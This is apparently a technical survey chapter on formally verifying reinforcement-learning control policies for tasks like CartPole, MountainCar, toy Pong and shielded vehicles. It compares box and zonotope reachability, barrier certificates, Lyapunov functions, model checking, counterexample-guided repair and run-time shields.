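The verifier in VESPA, by König and colleagues, works like the interval calculation above, but with boxes in four dimensions for CartPole. Each step has four parts:

1. Cut every box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action.
2. Apply the physics to each piece with interval arithmetic, and enclose the result in a new box.
3. Delete duplicates and boxes that lie inside another box with the same action.
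4. Check whether any remaining box extends outside the safe set.

The cuts are exact, so only the physics step introduces over-approximation. Suppose the pole's angle θ is between 0 and 0.10 radians and its angular velocity ω is between 0 and 1 radian per second. After 0.02 seconds, θ is between 0 and 0.12. It can reach 0.12 only if ω is 1, but the new box also contains θ = 0.12 with ω = 0, because a box stores a range for each variable but not how the variables are related.

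A zonotope keeps that connection. It consists of a centre c and several vectors, the generators, and contains every point

```
c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₘgₘ     with each α between −1 and 1
```

In two dimensions, a zonotope with two generators is a parallelogram. A linear step maps it to another parallelogram, and the verifier only has to multiply the centre and the generators by a matrix. In the pole example, the exact result has corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0), (0.12, 1) and (0.02, 1), and a zonotope represents it without error. But a test in the tree, such as θ ≤ 0.05, cuts off a piece that is 0.05 wide at the bottom and 0.03 wide at the top. Every zonotope looks the same after half a turn and this piece does not, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger zonotope.

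The better shape therefore depends on the task. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity are closely linked. In both cases, they rounded every bound outwards so that the computer's rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

#### Why the CartPole proofs stop early

König and colleagues verified 24 tree policies for CartPole, each up to seven tests deep. The proofs covered 63.8 steps on average, excluding policies for which the verifier ran out of memory before it found a possible violation. That is far more than earlier proofs for tree policies covered, but less than a third of the 200 steps in the specification. Repair, the subject of the next section, raised the average to at least 92.7 steps, but no run reached 200.

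Memory is one reason, because the boxes multiply as the tree cuts them. If their number rose by only 20% per step, a single box would become 83 million after 100 steps and almost seven quadrillion after 200. Deleting duplicates and contained boxes delays this growth without affecting the verdict. VESPA never merges neighbouring boxes. Merging would save much more memory, but the merged box would include the gap between them.

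The other reason is over-approximation. In a sample of 18,581 boxes, the median excess from a single step was at most 0.02% of the box's true width in any variable. But a box that is slightly too large may cross a threshold, and the verifier then has to follow an extra piece with the wrong action. Over many steps, such pieces can end up far from any state the cart can reach.

A further experiment suggests that this happens often. König and colleagues took the part of the start set that led to the first reported violation, divided it into 16 smaller boxes, and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe beyond the step of the original violation. The violation reported for that step was therefore a false alarm, although a real violation may occur later. König and colleagues conclude that their counterexamples represent concrete failures, mainly because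 training on them improves the policies, but this conclusion seems too strong for CartPole.

The verification works much better for MountainCar. There the property is reachability, so the verifier sets aside every zonotope that lies entirely inside the goal and follows the others. Any that remain after 200 steps count as unproved. König and colleagues divided the start positions into 16,384 narrow strips and verified each one separately. Verifying the whole set took a median of 23 seconds. Before repair, no tree was proved for every strip, though on average 55.7% of the strips were proved. In a coarser version of the test, 98.6% of the unproved strips contained a concrete episode that missed the goal, so nearly all of those verdicts were correct. After repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every start position.

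### Safety between the steps

All of these proofs check the state only once per time step. A real pole moves continuously, so it can leave the safe set and return between two checks. Suppose the pole is at 11.99 degrees and moving outwards at 6 degrees per second, while the cart pushes at about full strength and slows it at 600 degrees per second squared. After 0.01 seconds the pole is at 12.02 degrees, outside the safe set. After 0.02 seconds it is back at 11.99 degrees, and a step-by-step verifier has missed the violation.

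Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, addressed this gap. Their model has three parts: a differential equation for the environment, a decision tree, and a control period. The tree reads the state at the start of each period and holds its action constant until the next. Their cart-pole example has a period of 0.02 seconds and this policy:

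```
if θ ≤ −0.014:        push left
else if ω ≤ −0.201:   push left
else:                 push right
```

The verifier follows sets of states through the tree, as VESPA does, but it also has to enclose every state the system could pass through during each period. That extra work may be one reason the continuous-time proofs for MountainCar covered only part of the usual range of start positions.

Schilling and colleagues also proved that the general problem is undecidable without a limit on the horizon, even for the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every combination of tree and environment. With a fixed horizon the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm exists, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. Proofs are still possible for particular systems, as the one-variable example shows, but every verifier for unlimited horizons will fail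 on some safe policies.

### Invariants for an unlimited horizon

Bastani and colleagues proved that their policy for toy Pong never loses, however long the game lasts. Their proof uses a set of states to which the ball always returns, rather than one it never leaves. The set contains every state with the ball in the upper half of the field. When the ball falls from there, the paddle must hit it or the game ends, so it is enough to prove that a falling ball is moving up again within 40 steps. It then bounces off the top and falls again, and the same argument applies.

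For this to work, the 40-step claim must hold for every paddle position and every permitted ball speed, because any combination might occur later in the game. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree has constant actions, so the solver could use the exact dynamics. Each check took less than five seconds for a tree of 31 nodes. The first attempt failed with a genuine counterexample, in which the paddle missed a ball near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found that either correcting the tree or lengthening the paddle made the proof succeed.

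Bastani and colleagues found their set by thinking about the game. Predicate abstraction automates more of the search. The engineer picks some true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates, and these divide the state space into a finite number of regions. In the one-variable example, the predicates "x ≤ 0" and "|x| ≤ 0.5" are enough:

| From | The next state lies in | Possible next regions |
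|---|---|---|
| Left: −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0 | [−0.25, 0.2] | left, right |
| Right: 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | (−0.2, 0.25] | left, right |

No transition leads from the left or right region to an unsafe one, so the policy is safe forever. In larger problems, a solver checks each pair of regions A and B for a state in A from which the policy leads to B.

The answers can be misleading when combined. One state in A may lead to B, and another state in B may lead to danger, even though no single trajectory does both. The verifier must then check whether the dangerous path is real and, if not, add a predicate that separates the states in B reached from A from those that lead to danger. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this refinement for neural networks. In its experiments, this was the only approach that proved any policy safe.

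*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to policies that add up the outputs of several trees. It replaces the general-purpose solver with Veritas, a tool built for such ensembles. Veritas can answer only a limited range of queries, so the paper encodes the constraints that Veritas doesn't support as additional trees. The approach suits programmatic policies because it directly uses their structure, but the number of regions can double with every new predicate.

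### Barrier certificates

Instead of listing regions, a verifier can describe an invariant with a single function. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach for an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. Their method imitated a neural network with the one-line program

```
a = −12.05η − 5.87ω
```

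If the pendulum leans by 0.2 and moves outwards at 0.1, the program pushes back with about −3.0. If it leans by 0.2 but is returning at −0.5, the program pushes gently the other way, with about +0.5, which slows the return.

The pendulum starts with both variables between −20 and 20 degrees, and it is unsafe if either goes beyond 90. To prove that this never happens, the verifier looks for a function E, called a barrier certificate, with three properties:

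```
E(s) > 0           for every unsafe state s
E(s) ≤ 0           for every start state s
E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0   for every step from s to s′
```

E is zero or negative at the start and never increases, so it can never become positive. E is positive in every unsafe state, so the system cannot reach one. The states with E ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant.

The condition on each step is stricter than necessary. In the one-variable example, E(x) = x² − 0.09 describes exactly the invariant [−0.3, 0.3], but it is not a barrier certificate because E rises from −0.09 to −0.05 when the cart moves from x = 0 to x = 0.2. The function max(|x|, 0.2) − 0.3 describes the same set and satisfies all three conditions, because it is constant for |x| ≤ 0.2, where the cart jumps back and forth.

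Requiring E to stay at or below zero once it is there would be enough, but Zhu and colleagues use the stricter condition because it makes the search easier. They write E as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and if two sets of coefficients satisfy the strict conditions, so does any weighted average of the two. Efficient solvers exist for problems with this property.

The solver must also prove that a polynomial is never negative, which it does by trying to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² cannot be negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². The method therefore requires polynomial dynamics, so for the pendulum Zhu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial terms with polynomial approximations.

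The engineer has to choose the highest degree of the polynomial, and the choice can decide whether the proof succeeds. Zhu and colleagues report these verification times:

| Highest degree | Pendulum (2 variables) | Self-driving car (4 variables) | Eight-car platoon (16 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none found in 2 hours | none found in 2 hours | 173 seconds |
| 4 | 23 seconds | 24 seconds | 540 seconds |
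| 8 | 24 seconds | 25 seconds | none found in 2 hours |

A polynomial of degree two can describe only simple boundaries such as ellipses, and no such boundary worked for the pendulum or the car. A higher degree allows more complex boundaries but adds unknown coefficients. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients with two variables and 4,845 with 16 variables. At degree eight, a polynomial in 16 variables has more than 700,000.

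Zhu and colleagues found safe programs with invariants for all 15 of their test systems, the largest of which had 18 variables. In 2019 they proved a cart-pole program safe for all time, whereas VESPA failed to reach 200 steps seven years later. The problems were different, however. The 2019 program switched between four linear rules and could vary its force, while VESPA's trees can only push left or right at full strength. The 2019 work also used a different safe set, with a pole limit of 30 degrees and a cart limit of 0.3 metres. Still, for anyone who can choose the policy language, the comparison suggests that a smooth rule with a few branches may be much easier to prove safe than a tree with dozens of leaves, even though each of the tree's decisions is simpler.

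A search can fail even when the policy is safe. The certificate may need a higher degree or may not be a polynomial, or the invariant may not cover every start state. After a failure, Zhu and colleagues try again with a smaller set of start states, then cover the rest with additional programs.

### Lyapunov functions and stability

A barrier certificate shows that the system stays out of unsafe states, but not that it settles. In the one-variable example, the cart never comes to rest and ends up alternating between about 0.105 and −0.105.

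Proving stability requires a stronger kind of function, a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If the cart in the example could vary its push and used a = −2x, the dynamics would become x′ = 0.5x. V(x) = x² would then shrink to a quarter of its value at every step, which proves that x approaches zero.

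For the cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used the small tree from the section on specifications that imitates a classical controller. Its leaves contain linear functions of the state instead of constant actions. Their proof has three stages:

1. Take the linear function from the leaf that applies near the upright position, and ignore the rest of the tree.
2. Find a quadratic function V that decreases under a linear approximation of the physics.
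3. Switch to a more accurate polynomial approximation of degree five, and find the largest ρ for which V still decreases at every state with V ≤ ρ, apart from the target itself.

The search for ρ took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75, large enough to include the earlier region within 0.03 of zero. Bastani and colleagues also tried checking states one small cell at a time, but after more than ten minutes that method had covered a region with about 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

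To return to the full tree, they keep the part of the region where the chosen leaf applies. This step needs more care than they give it, because V can keep falling while the state crosses one of the tree's thresholds into a region where a different leaf determines the force. The argument is complete only if the whole set V ≤ ρ lies where the chosen leaf applies. The proof also assumes that the controller adjusts its force continuously, but the simulator updates it every 0.02 seconds.

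The region is small because V has to decrease everywhere in it under a single linear rule. Bastani and colleagues mention earlier work that joins many such regions, which could extend the result but would require a larger program and more proofs.

### Random environments

In a random environment, the same policy can succeed in one episode and fail in another from the same start state. The specification may then require only that the probability of failure stays below a limit. If the environment has finitely many states and known probabilities, software can compute this probability without running any episodes.

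A fixed policy and its environment together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A tool builds the chain from the start state. It computes the policy's action, adds each possible next state with its probability, and repeats this for every new state.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge. From the centre, it stays in the centre with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. At the edge, its policy is to step back, which works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot falls. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for the probability F of a failure within k steps:

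```
F(s, k) = 1                               if s is a failure state
F(s, 0) = 0                               if s is any other state
F(s, k) = Σ over s′ of P(s, s′)·F(s′, k − 1)   otherwise
```

For the robot, this gives:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fall, starting in the centre | 0 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Probability of a fall, starting at the edge | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.230 |

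With no limit on the number of steps, the robot keeps returning to the edge until it falls, so its probability of falling is 1. A failure probability is therefore meaningful only with a stated horizon.

Sampling would need millions of episodes to detect a very rare failure, but this calculation takes no more work for a rare failure than for a common one. Its main limit is the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applied the model checker Storm to policies for several small games. The policies were neural networks, but the tool uses only the actions a policy chooses, so it would work equally well on a program. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84. The Markov chain for that policy and environment had 15,625 states and almost 900,000 transitions,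 and building and checking it took 22 minutes.

Gross and Spieker's policies chose actions at random, with probabilities that depended on the state. A verifier must account for this randomness. In a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, the probability of a collision was 0 when they assumed that the policy always takes its most probable action, but 1 when they used the policy's actual random choices.

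A model checker can also compute the best probability that any policy could achieve. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, did this for Frozen Lake, a slippery four-by-four grid with holes. The best possible chance of reaching the goal is 0.822, so no amount of training can produce a policy that meets a specification requiring 0.9.

Gross also studied a taxi that has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger when it has less than four units of fuel. Here, language models created the policies by directly writing the weights of small neural networks. One policy chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. The taxi's route evidently led through one of the few states where the policy was wrong.

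Continuous states do not fit into a finite chain. Dividing each of CartPole's four variables into 100 values would give 100 million states, and the result would still be an approximation. Bacci and Parker instead group similar states and give each transition between groups a range of probabilities. If the chance of falling varies between 0.1 and 0.2 within a group, the calculation can use 0.2 for the whole group. This gives a guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability over a fixed horizon. If the limit is too high to be useful, the tool splits the groups with the widest ranges and repeats the calculation. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann take a similar approach in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, which extends predicate abstraction to probabilities.

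Most of the difficulty in Bacci and Parker's work comes from the neural policy, whose action probabilities can vary widely within a group. A decision tree with constant actions would avoid this problem if the groups followed its thresholds, and only the randomness of the environment would remain.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in how far a proof reaches and in what an engineer can conclude when it fails:

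| Method | Horizon | Main assumptions | Largest case shown | Meaning of a failed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT unrolling | fixed | linear or piecewise-linear dynamics | CartPole for 10 steps, with up to eight trees | a counterexample is real in the model; a timeout is inconclusive |
| Boxes or zonotopes | fixed | known deterministic dynamics | MountainCar for 200 steps; CartPole for about 64 on average, or at least 93 after repair | possible false alarm, or too little memory |
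| Sets in continuous time | fixed | differential equations and a fixed control period | MountainCar from part of its start positions | possible false alarm |
| Return to a chosen set | unlimited | piecewise-linear dynamics and a minimum ball speed | toy Pong, five variables and 31 nodes | a real miss in the model |
| Predicate abstraction | unlimited | transitions that the solver can express | tree ensembles, on benchmarks from work on neural policies | possible false alarm; more predicates may help |
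| Barrier certificate | unlimited | polynomial dynamics and program | 18 variables | inconclusive; another polynomial may work |
| Lyapunov function | unlimited, with convergence | polynomial dynamics near the target | cart-pole within 0.03 of upright and at rest | inconclusive; a smaller region may work |
| Model checking of a Markov chain | fixed or unlimited | finitely many states with known probabilities | 40,960 states | the policy misses the required probability in the model |
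| Markov model with probability ranges | fixed | known dynamics, grouped continuous states | small reinforcement learning benchmarks | the upper limit may be too high; smaller groups may help |

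## Repairing a policy that fails and guarding it at run time

When a verifier reports a violation, an engineer must first check whether the policy can really fail. If it can, the remedies range from editing one branch of the program to adding a second controller that overrides the policy. After any change to the program, the engineer must run the verifier again, because a different action can lead to states that the old proof did not cover.

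### Is the failure real?

How to check a counterexample depends on what the verifier returns. An SMT solver returns a single trajectory, which the engineer can check by running the policy in the simulator from the trajectory's first state. If the solver used a linear approximation of the physics, the simulated trajectory may differ from the solver's, in which case the engineer needs to fix the approximation before changing the policy.

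A verifier that tracks boxes or zonotopes returns a whole region, which may contain states the system never reaches. There the engineer can work through three steps:

1. Sample many start states from the part of the start set that led to the violation, and run an episode from each. One failed episode proves that the failure is real.
2. If every episode succeeds, divide that part of the start set into smaller pieces and verify each one. If all the pieces pass, the report was a false alarm.
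3. If the failure is real, check whether any policy could have avoided it.

König and colleagues used the first step on MountainCar, where nearly all the reported failures were real, and the second step on CartPole, where most of the reported failures they examined were false alarms.

The episodes in the first step must begin in the start set. Suppose the verifier reports a fall at step 65, and the engineer starts an episode from a state in the box that the verifier computed for step 55. A fall in that episode would show that the policy handles that state badly, but the cart may never reach that state from a permitted start.

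The third step matters because retraining cannot help when the task is impossible, such as saving a pole that starts at 11.9 degrees and is swinging quickly outwards. In that case, the engineer would have to change the start set or the machine.

### Repairing toy Pong by hand

In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues trained a 31-node decision tree to imitate a neural network. Both played perfectly over 50 test games, but the solver found a start state from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The network did not lose from this state, so the fault probably arose when the tree imitated it. The network may have had other faults, but nobody could check for them.

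By examining the counterexample, Bastani and colleagues found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a new test at the top of the tree:

```
if the state is in the bad region:  take a safer action
else:                               use the original tree
```

This leaves every decision outside the region unchanged, so the edit is easy to review. The solver then proved that the new tree never loses.

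Their second fix was to make the paddle one unit longer. The player loses when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen too far from the centre of the paddle:

```
lost when:  y = 0  and  |x − x_paddle| ≥ L
```

Here L, half the paddle's length, rose from 4 to 4.5. A ball that lands 4.2 units from the centre used to end the game and now bounces back. The solver proved this version safe as well.

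Lengthening the paddle changes the problem without changing the policy. The tree still makes the same bad decision near the edge, but that decision no longer loses the game. This can be a sensible repair for someone who designs the machine, just as a designer might give stronger brakes to a robot that reacts late. It doesn't help if the paddle's length is fixed, and the proof doesn't cover the original paddle.

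Both repairs depended on a person understanding one counterexample in a small tree. VESPA's verifier can return many violating boxes at once, for trees with up to 128 leaves. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues suggested automatic repair as future work.

### Retraining on counterexamples

VESPA automates the repair by turning the verifier's counterexamples into training material. Each round has four steps:

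1. Verify the tree and collect the boxes that leave the safe set or never reach the goal.
2. Trace each box back in time by undoing the recorded actions one by one.
3. Train the tree further with PPO, starting half of the episodes in the traced-back regions and half in the usual start set.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it only if the proof has improved (on CartPole, an equally long proof is enough).

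The second step is necessary because there is nothing to learn from a pole that has already passed 12 degrees. On CartPole, VESPA goes back ten time steps, or 0.2 seconds, to a point where a different action may still save the pole. On MountainCar, it goes back all 200 time steps, because the mistake that made the car miss the goal may have happened at the beginning.

The third step trains the tree on states that ordinary episodes would rarely visit. One round has 100,000 simulated steps, enough for about 500 full-length CartPole episodes. If failing starts were as rare as the 12 in 100 million from the section on benchmarks, 500 ordinary episodes would have about a one in 17,000 chance of including even one. The other half of the episodes begin from the usual start set so that the tree does not get worse at handling normal starts.

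Some of the traced-back regions may be false alarms. These waste training time but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier checks every new tree from the original start set.

König and colleagues compared VESPA with a version that drew every training episode from the usual start set. Everything else was the same, including the use of the verifier to accept or reject each new tree:

| | Before repair | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
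|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean verified safe steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

About three-quarters of the gain on CartPole also appeared without counterexamples. Further training alone helped, probably because both versions penalized the first unsafe state by 100 points and discarded trees with shorter proofs. The clearest benefit of the counterexamples was speed, since VESPA needed two rounds to reach the level that the version without them reached after ten.

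The final gap on CartPole is hard to measure. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without, so many of the results are only lower bounds. After three rounds, when fewer runs had hit the memory limit, VESPA was ahead in 26 pairs of runs and behind in five.

On MountainCar, the difference between 53 and 46 could be due to chance. In paired runs, VESPA proved a larger share of the start positions 13 times and a smaller share 5 times. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. Both versions are useful, since none of the original trees had a complete proof.

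The longer CartPole proofs came with a lower return. König and colleagues suggest this is because training episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. A tree that drops the pole at step 300 meets the 200-step specification but loses 200 points. This can only be part of the explanation, because the version without counterexamples had the same cut-off and lost only 19 points. Spending half of the training on unusual states probably reduced performance on ordinary ones. The median return after VESPA was still 492, so a minority of the trees account for most of the loss. VESPA accepts a CartPole tree without checking its return, and an engineer could add a minimum return as a second condition.

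*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses a similar loop for neural controllers. It trains a controller together with a certificate, uses a verifier to find states that violate the certificate's conditions, and adds points near those states to the training data. It can train near the violating states because each condition concerns a single step. VESPA's specification concerns a whole run, so VESPA has to look earlier in the run for the cause of a violation.

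### Searching for a program with a proof

Retraining starts with a complete policy and tries to extend its proof. Zhu and colleagues instead built the program in pieces, each with its own proof. Their method, counterexample-guided synthesis, works like this:

1. Choose a start state that no proof covers yet.
2. Fit a simple program, such as a linear rule, that imitates a neural teacher from the start states in a box around it. The fit includes a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
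3. Look for an invariant that proves the program safe from that box. If there is none, halve the size of the box and return to step 2.
4. Add the program and its invariant to the policy, and repeat until the invariants cover the whole start set.

A "counterexample" here is a start state without a proof, and the program may be perfectly safe from it.

One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, a system with a position x and a velocity y:

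```
rate of change of x:  y
rate of change of y:  −0.6y − x − x³ + a

start set:  −2.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.5  and  −2 ≤ y ≤ 2
safe set:   −5 ≤ x ≤ 5      and  −5 ≤ y ≤ 5
```

The search began at x = −0.46, y = −0.36 and found the rule a = 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant contains every state at which a certain polynomial of degree four, E₁, is zero or negative. At the start state x = 2.249, y = 2, however, E₁ is about 1,129, so the proof does not cover it. The search continued from there and found a second rule, whose polynomial E₂ is about −164 at the same state. The two invariants together cover the start set, which gives this program:

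```
if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0:        a = 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0:   a = 0.88x − 2.34y
else:                   abort
```

Switching between the rules is safe. The first rule keeps the system in the first invariant. From a state that only the second invariant covers, the second rule keeps the system in the second invariant. If the next state is also in the first invariant, the first rule takes over. The program therefore never reaches the last line.

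The method may run forever, because the boxes can keep shrinking without covering the start set. But it finished on all 15 test systems, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes, and no program needed more than four rules.

The neural teacher made the search easier. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear rule directly for a pendulum with very weak control and failed despite many attempts at tuning. When they had the rule imitate a trained network instead, they quickly found one that worked.

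### Using the program as a shield

A program with a proof can also protect a neural network that has none. At each step, the shield predicts where the network's action would lead:

```
s′ = predicted next state if the network's action is used

if s′ is inside the invariant:  use the network's action
else:                           use the program's action
```

If the current state is inside the invariant, the next state will be too, whichever branch applies. The combined system is therefore safe as long as the prediction is correct, and nobody has to analyse the network.

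Zhu and colleagues tested each network for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. Seven of the 15 networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. Six of the other eight are in this table, where the last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle:

| System | Failures without shield | Interventions with shield | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
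|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shields prevented all of the failures. Even for the oscillator, they changed fewer than 2% of the decisions. One dangerous episode can require many interventions, because the network may output another unsafe action immediately after the shield corrects the first. About a quarter of the interventions for the oscillator were unnecessary, because the original action would have been safe.

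A more detailed invariant can reduce unnecessary interventions, but it takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from four to eight cut interventions by 4% but increased the extra computing time from 7% to 27%, which would be a poor trade for most controllers.

The results in the last column make it unclear whether the network is needed. The program is safe on its own, so the network's only benefit is performance. On CartPole, the network settles almost three times as fast as the program, which may justify the more complicated system. On the quadcopter, it saves fewer than three steps, so many engineers would probably prefer to deploy the program alone.

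#### Keeping the shield up to date

A shield's prediction depends on a model of the machine, and the machine can change. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle driving among ten obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle at least as long as the braking distance:

```
braking distance = m·v² / (2·F)
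```

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F the maximum braking force. With a mass of 1, a speed of 2 and a force of 2, the vehicle needs one unit of distance to stop. If worn brakes halve the force, it needs two units, but a shield with the old value still allows it to come within one.

In the simulation, vehicles with weak brakes or a high mass collided with obstacles when the shield used outdated values. Entering the correct values eliminated the collisions in every setting tested. With weak brakes, the corrected shield also intervened more often, as it should.

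Stolz and colleagues warn against judging a shielded policy by its intervention rate. Lighter vehicles triggered more interventions but reached their goals about as often as before, or more often. Success rate and return are better measures of performance.

A larger change can require a new shield. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in CartPole by 0.15 metres, the original network failed three times in 1,000 runs. They found a program and invariant for the new shield in 239 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shield prevented all the failures with only eight interventions.

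### Safe training with REVEL

All of these remedies apply after training, which is too late if the robot learns in the real world and can break something on the way. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, put the shield into the training process. Their method, REVEL, resembles a safe version of PROPEL. Its policy combines a neural network f, a verified program g and the program's invariant φ:

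```
h(s) = f(s)   if every next state that f(s) could cause lies in φ
       g(s)   otherwise
```

The phrase "could cause" refers to a worst-case model of the environment, which gives a set of possible next states instead of a single prediction. An engineer supplies this model and a first program with a proof. REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current program.
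2. Update: improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the program as its shield.
3. Project: find a new verified program that imitates the improved policy, and use it as the next shield.

The program applies a different linear rule in each region of the state space. To refine it, REVEL divides one region in two and fits a separate rule to each half. Before adjusting a rule, it proves that a range of coefficients is safe. Suppose the current rule is a = −12η, and the verifier proves every coefficient between −13 and −11 safe. If imitating the network would move the coefficient to −10.4, REVEL stops at −11 and computes a new safe range around that value. The rule can therefore change a lot over many small steps, each proved safe, and the verifier never has to analyse the network.

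Updating the shield matters because a cautious shield can prevent the network from learning. Whenever the program overrides the network, the outcome contains no information about the network's action. Anderson and colleagues' error bound accordingly grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

They compared REVEL with two methods on ten control tasks. DDPG received a penalty for unsafe behaviour as part of its reward. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) has a separate safety cost and tries to keep its average below a limit. Each method trained with five seeds. The table shows the average number of safety violations per training run on five of the tasks:

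| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with a speed limit, one dimension | 0 | 0 |
| The same with random disturbances | 1,130 | 8,526 |
| Pendulum with a limit on its speed | 92 | 9,906 |
| Following another car | 4 | 673 |
| Driving around an obstacle and back | 4,956 | 22 |

Both methods violated the safety rule on eight of the ten tasks. REVEL rules out such violations within its worst-case model. The comparison is a little unfair to CPO, which limits average cost and does not guarantee that every episode will be safe. Anderson and colleagues lowered CPO's permitted cost from 25 to 1, but that still allows violations.

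Safety did not generally reduce performance. REVEL did better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two. It also beat a version with a fixed shield on four tasks. In the car-following task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down first, while those using the DDPG and CPO policies braked too late and crashed. REVEL's policy closed the gap faster than the fixed shield allowed and still stopped in time.

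The main drawback was computation time. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time on new shields. The slowest shield updates took almost eight hours, compared with just over an hour for the network on the same task. The other two tasks had simpler safety rules, and the shields took less than two minutes on each.

REVEL's guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps in the experiments, and it relies on a hand-built model that does not change during training. If the real environment behaves in a way the model doesn't cover, the shield may allow an unsafe action.

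### Choosing a remedy

A shield adds overhead at every step, while a repair adds it only once, at the start. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two when new obstacles appear after deployment. Its repair method keeps the old neural policy and barrier certificate everywhere except in a box around the new obstacle. Inside the box, it first tries to adjust only the certificate, then the policy as well, and finally retrains both. A last check ensures that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box. The extra node in toy Pong was also a local repair, made by hand.

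These are the results for two of their test systems over 200 runs:

| | Repair: total time | Repair: success | Shield: total time | Shield: success | Shield: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B1, one new obstacle | 68 s | 100% | 270 s | 100% | 622 |
| System B1, three new obstacles | 96 s | 100% | 573 s | 97% | 1,354 |
| System B2, one new obstacle | 50 s | 100% | 102 s | 100% | 241 |
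| System B2, three new obstacles | 115 s | 100% | 159 s | 99% | 389 |

With one obstacle in B1, the shield took about 1.3 seconds per run, so the repair saved time overall after about 50 runs. With three obstacles in B2, it did so after about 145 runs. If an obstacle disappears after a few runs, the shield takes less time than a repair. The system also needs protection during the repair, which took more than 15 minutes for the first obstacle in a pendulum task.

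The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | What the proof covers | Main cost | What must stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| New node in the toy Pong tree | all future play, above a minimum ball speed | a person's study of one counterexample | the corrected tree |
| Longer paddle | the same, for the changed game | a change to the machine | the longer paddle |
| VESPA | 200 steps on MountainCar in most runs; at least 93 on average on CartPole | several rounds of training and proof; lower return on CartPole | the new tree |
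| Counterexample-guided synthesis | unlimited time, from the whole start set | up to 20 minutes of search; slower control than a network | the program |
| Verified program as a shield | unlimited time, from the whole start set | 2 to 21% more computing time | network, program, invariant and an accurate model |
| REVEL | a fixed number of steps, during training as well | up to almost eight hours of shield updates | network, program, invariant and a worst-case model |
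| Local repair of a neural policy | unlimited time, for the obstacles found so far | seconds to minutes per obstacle | old and new policies, and the rule for switching |

Every proof in the table assumes a correct model, but only the shields need that model at run time. Repair is therefore usually the better first choice for someone who already has a programmatic policy. It leaves one program to maintain, with no second controller that could have its own faults. A shield makes more sense when a network performs much better than any verified program, or when the repair leaves some states unproved.

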